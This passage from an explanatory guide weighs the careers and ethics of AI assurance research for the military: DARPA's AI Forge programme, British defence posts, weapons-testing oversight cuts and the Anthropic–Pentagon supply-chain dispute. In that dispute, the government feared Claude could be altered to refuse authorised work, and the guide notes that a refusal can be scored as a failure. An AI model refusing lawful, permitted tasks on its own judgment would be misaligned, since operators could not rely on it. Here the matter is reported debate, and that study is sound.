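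A university first joins the programme's forum. When a cycle opens, the university can submit a five-page abstract on one of the published challenges. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, at their own expense, and then chooses the winners. Each winner negotiates a subcontract with Riverside Research, works for 12 months and demonstrates the results to the council.

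Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If it sends two, the reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. At a university with a dozen AI groups, the groups must therefore compete with each other first, and a junior researcher may find it easier to join a senior colleague's bid. Researchers can also join another university's team without using up their own university's place. National laboratories cannot take part, but companies and consultants can work under a university if Riverside Research agrees. Someone at an independent safety organisation is most likely to take part this way.

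The principal investigator, who leads the project, must spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on it. Principal investigators and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B work visa may be the technical lead but not a deputy. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and be approved before the pitch stage.

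*AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA's June 2026 notice to universities, gives an expected cost of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. The first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, including overheads. If a university's overheads add half to its direct costs, that leaves $1 million, enough for eight researchers at $125,000 each. This is a large grant by academic standards, but it lasts only a year. An American doctorate commonly takes five or more, so a supervisor who hires students on one award will need other money to keep them.

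On top of the cap, DARPA promises university teams access to "frontier-scale compute and models", with "frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. In the first cycle, this access was through the cloud, and applicants had to estimate how much computing they would need. Cloud access may be enough to test how a model behaves, but many interpretability methods need the model's internal parameters, which companies guard closely. A team planning such work should find out what access it will get before designing the project.

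Publication terms are much better than at Dstl. AI Forge pays for "fundamental research", which under long-standing US policy means work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Teams are also expected to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the code. This suits safety researchers who want others to adopt their methods, but may not suit a university that hopes to sell them. DARPA told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond to its June notice.

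DARPA says it received nearly 130 responses to that notice. The first cycle had closed by late August, when GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. GovSignals had published the second cycle's challenges by late November, but no first-cycle award seems to have been made public by early December. DARPA expects to make only "several" awards a year. If 100 universities apply in a cycle and five win, each has a one-in-twenty chance, though unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas and try again about every six months.

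### Smaller projects and British contracts

DARPA has also tried a much smaller scheme for alignment researchers. AE Studio's *AICRAFT* (2026), a call for applications on LessWrong, offered each of six researchers a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would receive $1,000 for an idea and about four hours of time, and the engineers would do more than 60 hours of work. The best projects might then get a three-month extension. Applications closed in March 2026.

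This lets a researcher find out whether they like working with DARPA, with little commitment and no career change. The terms were less clear than AI Forge's. One reader asked who would own the results, whether researchers would get the data and code, and what they would have to do before publishing. A final report was promised in the post, but nobody answered those questions in the discussion beneath it. Anyone joining a similar scheme should get the answers in writing first.

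In Britain, researchers can also work outside the civil service, for one of Dstl's suppliers or a body such as the Alan Turing Institute. Dstl requires everyone in its supply chain to pass the government's baseline security screening, and suppliers may need its permission before bringing in a subcontractor. More sensitive work needs more vetting. An advert for the Turing's AI security team, *Data Scientist, Defence and National Security*, made eligibility for Developed Vetting essential, so the ten-year residence rule can apply outside the civil service too.

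It also doesn't guarantee a free choice of problem. Another of the institute's defence adverts, *Data Scientist* (2026), says that data scientists carry out investigations "based on tasking from" defence and security partners. The work includes developing and presenting new methods, which should give a researcher more to show a future employer than a purely classified job would.

### Is it a good career move?

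The strongest career reason to join Dstl is practical experience that is hard to get elsewhere. A researcher there could watch a vehicle fail in a field trial, ask its operators what they had expected, and help decide what evidence would justify using it again, whereas an academic may spend years testing models on public datasets without meeting anyone who has to rely on the results. The Ministry of Defence and National Physical Laboratory adverts suggest that other public employers want these skills and pay more for them.

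Experience inside government also helps people who later want to influence policy. They learn who can approve a project, what a risk owner will accept as evidence, and why good research sometimes goes unused. Dstl offers secondments to industry and universities, so staff can stay in touch with civilian research.

Slow hiring is a drawback, especially for someone between jobs. Dstl publishes no typical vetting time on its recruitment page. At HMGCC, a government engineering centre that clears all its staff to the highest level, vetting can take four to six months. Vetting may be quicker for a Dstl post that needs lower clearance. Even so, applicants are safer keeping their current job until their clearance comes through.

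Secrecy becomes a bigger problem as a researcher's career goes on. Someone with five years of classified work may be very good at it and still have little to show a university or an AI company. Skills in this field can also become outdated within a year or two, and researchers who work mainly on closed networks may struggle to keep up because new models tend to arrive there late.

For a British researcher whose main interest is frontier AI, AISI looks like the better choice. It pays more, at least in senior technical posts, and works directly with the companies that build the models. Its researchers also have more freedom, since AISI's *Research Scientist* lists defining and leading research agendas among the duties. Dstl makes more sense for someone who wants to learn how to test vehicles, sensors and other equipment, and who can accept that much of the work will stay secret. In the United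 States, a university team with defence funding is usually the safer first step, because its members can publish and can leave when the project ends. A term as program manager is worth considering later, once a researcher has an idea that takes several teams to test.

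## Is it right to do safety research for the military?

Supporters of military safety research argue that it keeps dangerous systems out of use, while critics argue that it brings more AI into use, and sooner. Assurance can do either, and a lot depends on whether a failed test stops or changes anything.

The answer may also depend on the job. A researcher might take a salaried post at Dstl, accept a DARPA award at a university, or help make a missile better at recognising its target. Someone who would never work on the missile might happily take a grant to study why neural networks fail.

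### The arguments for

The most practical argument for doing this research is that armed forces will use AI anyway. If an army is going to use software that picks out enemy trucks in drone video, somebody should first find out whether it mistakes ambulances for trucks, because that mistake could lead the army to hit an ambulance.

The Pentagon's recent behaviour supports the premise. In 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over what the military could use the company's Claude models for, and it turned to other suppliers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more companies' models joined Google's on the department's AI portal in August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

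But even if an army will use AI anyway, testing can affect which systems it uses, where, and how soon. A commander who doubts the truck-spotting software may keep it away from towns, and a good test result could persuade them to use it there. "They will do it anyway" would also excuse almost any job someone else is willing to do. It is more useful to ask what would happen if this particular researcher refused. If a less careful tester would take the post, refusing puts ambulances at greater risk. If nobody would take it, the project might be delayed or go ahead untested.

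Another argument is that democracies are entitled to defend themselves, and if a country may have an army, it is hard to see why checking the army's equipment would be wrong. Some Dstl staff see the work as a duty. Dstl's staff profile *Robecca* describes an AI ethics specialist from a military family who wanted to "give back to my country". She is proudest of a workshop at which about 80 military lawyers and academics from five allied countries compared how they review the legality of AI-enabled weapons. Dstl chose whom to profile, and it is unlikely to publicise staff who have doubts.

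The right of self-defence does not cover every war, and researchers join a defence agency before knowing which wars will come. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even if they obey the laws of war. If McMahan is right, people who knowingly equip those soldiers may share some of the blame. A civilian researcher can resign more easily than a soldier, but the agency can keep using the research.

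Insiders can also object to systems that outsiders never hear about. Under the British rules, staff must not adopt an AI system if gaps in the evidence leave too much risk, so an honest report could keep a system out of service. Alignment researchers who support AI Forge add that their methods will reach military systems only if researchers deal with the military. Critics reply that testers usually only advise and somebody else decides. They also argue that a method that keeps an AI agent within its operator's instructions helps the operator whatever the instructions are.

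### The arguments against

Doubts about reliability are one reason militaries don't use AI more, so research that removes those doubts may speed up its use. AI Forge's sponsors hope for this, and according to NSF, the programme's hypothesis is that its research can "accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies.

Safer software can still do more harm if an army uses it much more. Suppose an army uses its truck-spotting software 100 times a month, and the software marks a civilian vehicle as a target once a month. Assurance work cuts the error rate to a fifth, and the army starts using the software 1,000 times a month. The software now makes two such errors a month instead of one. But if the 900 extra uses replace decisions by human analysts who were wrong one time in 50, total errors fall from 19 a month to two. The outcome depends on whether the army attacks more targets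 or chooses the same number more carefully, and the assurance team doesn't make that decision.

Researchers also cannot control what others do with their work. The Australian philosopher John Forge argued in *Designed to Kill* (2012) that weapons research is wrong because it gives people the means to harm. Forge thinks even a just cause at the time doesn't make it right, because a design outlasts the war it was meant for and its inventor cannot know who will use it next.

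Forge's argument applies most clearly to people who design weapons. A method for detecting a fogged camera lens is not a weapon, although it would work in a missile as well as in a supply drone. Refusing military money would not keep the method out of missiles, because armies can read civilian papers. But a researcher who accepts the money lets a military funder choose the problem, which makes military use more likely.

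Secrecy makes both worries worse. Voters can't object to a system they have never heard of, and a tester who thinks it unsafe may be unable to tell them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a drone's blind spot would help an enemy exploit it. Governments can partly make up for the secrecy by giving inspectors and legislators access to classified results. That works only if the inspectors have enough staff and someone acts on what they find.

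Assurance research could also contribute to an arms race. If one country's AI becomes good enough to use in battle, its rivals may rush to deploy their own with less testing. Assurance researchers can fairly reply that they are not the main cause. They can add that reliable systems are less likely to start a fight by mistake, for example by giving a false missile warning, which is dangerous to both sides. But a rival still sees a more usable weapon and has little way of knowing how carefully it was tested.

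One of the best-informed critics is Heidy Khlaaf, who helped write the safety-case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues produced for Dstl. She later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. *Mind the Gap*, her 2024 paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that worry about AI-designed biological and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from the military's present use of AI for surveillance and choosing targets. It also warned that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep such models out of those systems altogether.

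A 2025 paper by Khlaaf and West, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace the established methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones and use talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. Khlaaf wants AI to meet the standards that engineers already apply to other safety-critical systems, so she is not against assurance, but she thinks much of what is now called AI safety falls short of those standards.

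Defence officials might answer that nobody can yet meet those standards with a large language model, so insisting on them amounts to a ban that rivals would ignore. This objection is serious for tasks where delay kills people, but weaker for choosing targets, because a model that is easy to fool could be a military liability as well as a danger to civilians.

### What happens when a test fails

Bad test results have sometimes stopped or changed a weapon, which suggests that assurance can restrain armed forces, though most of these cases predate modern AI. In 1985 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor test results, although the army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. In the same decade James Burton, an air force colonel in the Pentagon, insisted on firing at Bradley armoured vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition, as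 they would be in battle. His superiors tried to transfer him, but the tests went ahead. The army changed the vehicle to protect its crew better, and Congress made such tests a legal requirement.

A more recent case involved software as well as hardware. In 2022, soldiers who tested an augmented-reality headset made by Microsoft reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress refused most of the money to buy more headsets, and the army ordered a redesign.

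Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle is a less encouraging example. The Ministry of Defence halted trials in 2020 and 2021 because noise and vibration were harming crews. An official review found that staff had not acted on earlier warnings, and that the ministry had a culture of treating safety as less important than cost and time when buying equipment. In November 2025, soon after ministers declared the vehicle ready for operations, about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise and the army again stopped using it. Testers had found the problem years earlier, so more testing alone would not have solved it.

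In the American cases, someone outside the project saw the results and had power over the funding. Congress had set up the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to make this more likely. The armed services run the tests. The office approves the test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress, but it cannot cancel a weapon itself.

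In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said redundant functions were slowing the fielding of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. The Pentagon also ended the office's work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank that supplied much of the office's analysis, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

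A year later, figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, showed that staffing had partly recovered and that the list of weapons under oversight was much shorter.

| | Before the cuts | Just after | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | not given |

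Even with the shorter list, the office has about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 3.0. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They told the auditors that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost normal access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

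GAO noted that the list became shorter for more than one reason, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. One programme no longer on the list is a new army assault aircraft meant to replace or supplement part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cited this as evidence that the cuts would put troops at risk. So far there is mainly evidence of weaker oversight, not of accidents, though accidents caused by poor testing could take years to appear.

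The cuts weaken the claim that testers can stop unsafe systems, at least in the United States, because a defense secretary can shrink the office that is supposed to report failures. They are also a reason to want good people in that office. Testers at DARPA have less direct influence over which systems are used, because a failed test there normally ends or redirects a research project, and a military service could still buy a similar system from someone else.

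### Protest and refusal

Some AI workers have tried to influence military AI by refusing to build it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but other companies continued the project. Google dropped the promise in 2025, and its Gemini models are now available on the Pentagon's portal.

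The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies to find out whether the protesters' views were shared by the wider profession. *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* (2020) reported that 39 per cent felt neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI, 38 per cent felt positive and 24 per cent felt negative, including only 7 per cent who felt extremely negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems, and humanitarian projects were the most popular kind, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020).

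CSET sent the survey behind these figures to several thousand people, so the response rate was probably 5 per cent or less, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. The questions about battlefield work described headsets and other aids for soldiers, not weapons that choose their own targets.

Other surveys from the period found more unease about weapons. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 1,178 software engineers and computer science alumni between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to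 other military work, such as logistics. All three surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which may have changed people's minds.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when the company refused only two uses of AI, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported military use of AI in general, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted its suppliers to allow "any lawful use".

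Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about assurance. Amodei wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them and that they needed oversight that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. If that research had gone ahead and succeeded, it would have removed one of the company's two reasons for refusing.

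The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, and in August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

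In September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

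On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may turn down military business, but that if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system, the armed forces cannot be sure the system will work when they need it. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to set military policy. But the law can lag behind the technology. Amodei gave the example that officials can buy detailed records of Americans' movements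 without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

The case shows that assurance researchers' findings depend heavily on how they define failure. Anthropic regarded its restrictions as safeguards, while the appeals court accepted that they could make Claude unreliable for military operations. A team that measures only how well a model follows military instructions would count a refusal as a failure.

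### Grants, posts and weapons

Taking research funding is the easiest of these choices to defend morally, provided the researcher can publish. Others can then check the work and use it for civilian purposes, and the researcher can stop when the award ends. Anyone taking the money should still ask whether they would have chosen the problem without it, and whether they could accept the work's most likely military use.

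A staff post is a bigger commitment because the work can change after the researcher has joined. Someone hired to test supply drones may find that the next customer wants help with a targeting system. Before accepting, applicants can ask whether staff may decline a project on grounds of conscience, who sees a failed test result, and who can overrule it. They can also ask when a bad result last changed or stopped a project. A manager may be unable to name the system but should be able to describe what happened.

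Whether it is right to work on weapons depends most on what the researcher objects to. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they might hit the wrong people has good reason to help test them, if the testers are free to report that a weapon isn't fit for use. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide whom to kill should avoid this work, because making such a weapon more accurate wouldn't address that objection and would make the weapon easier to approve.
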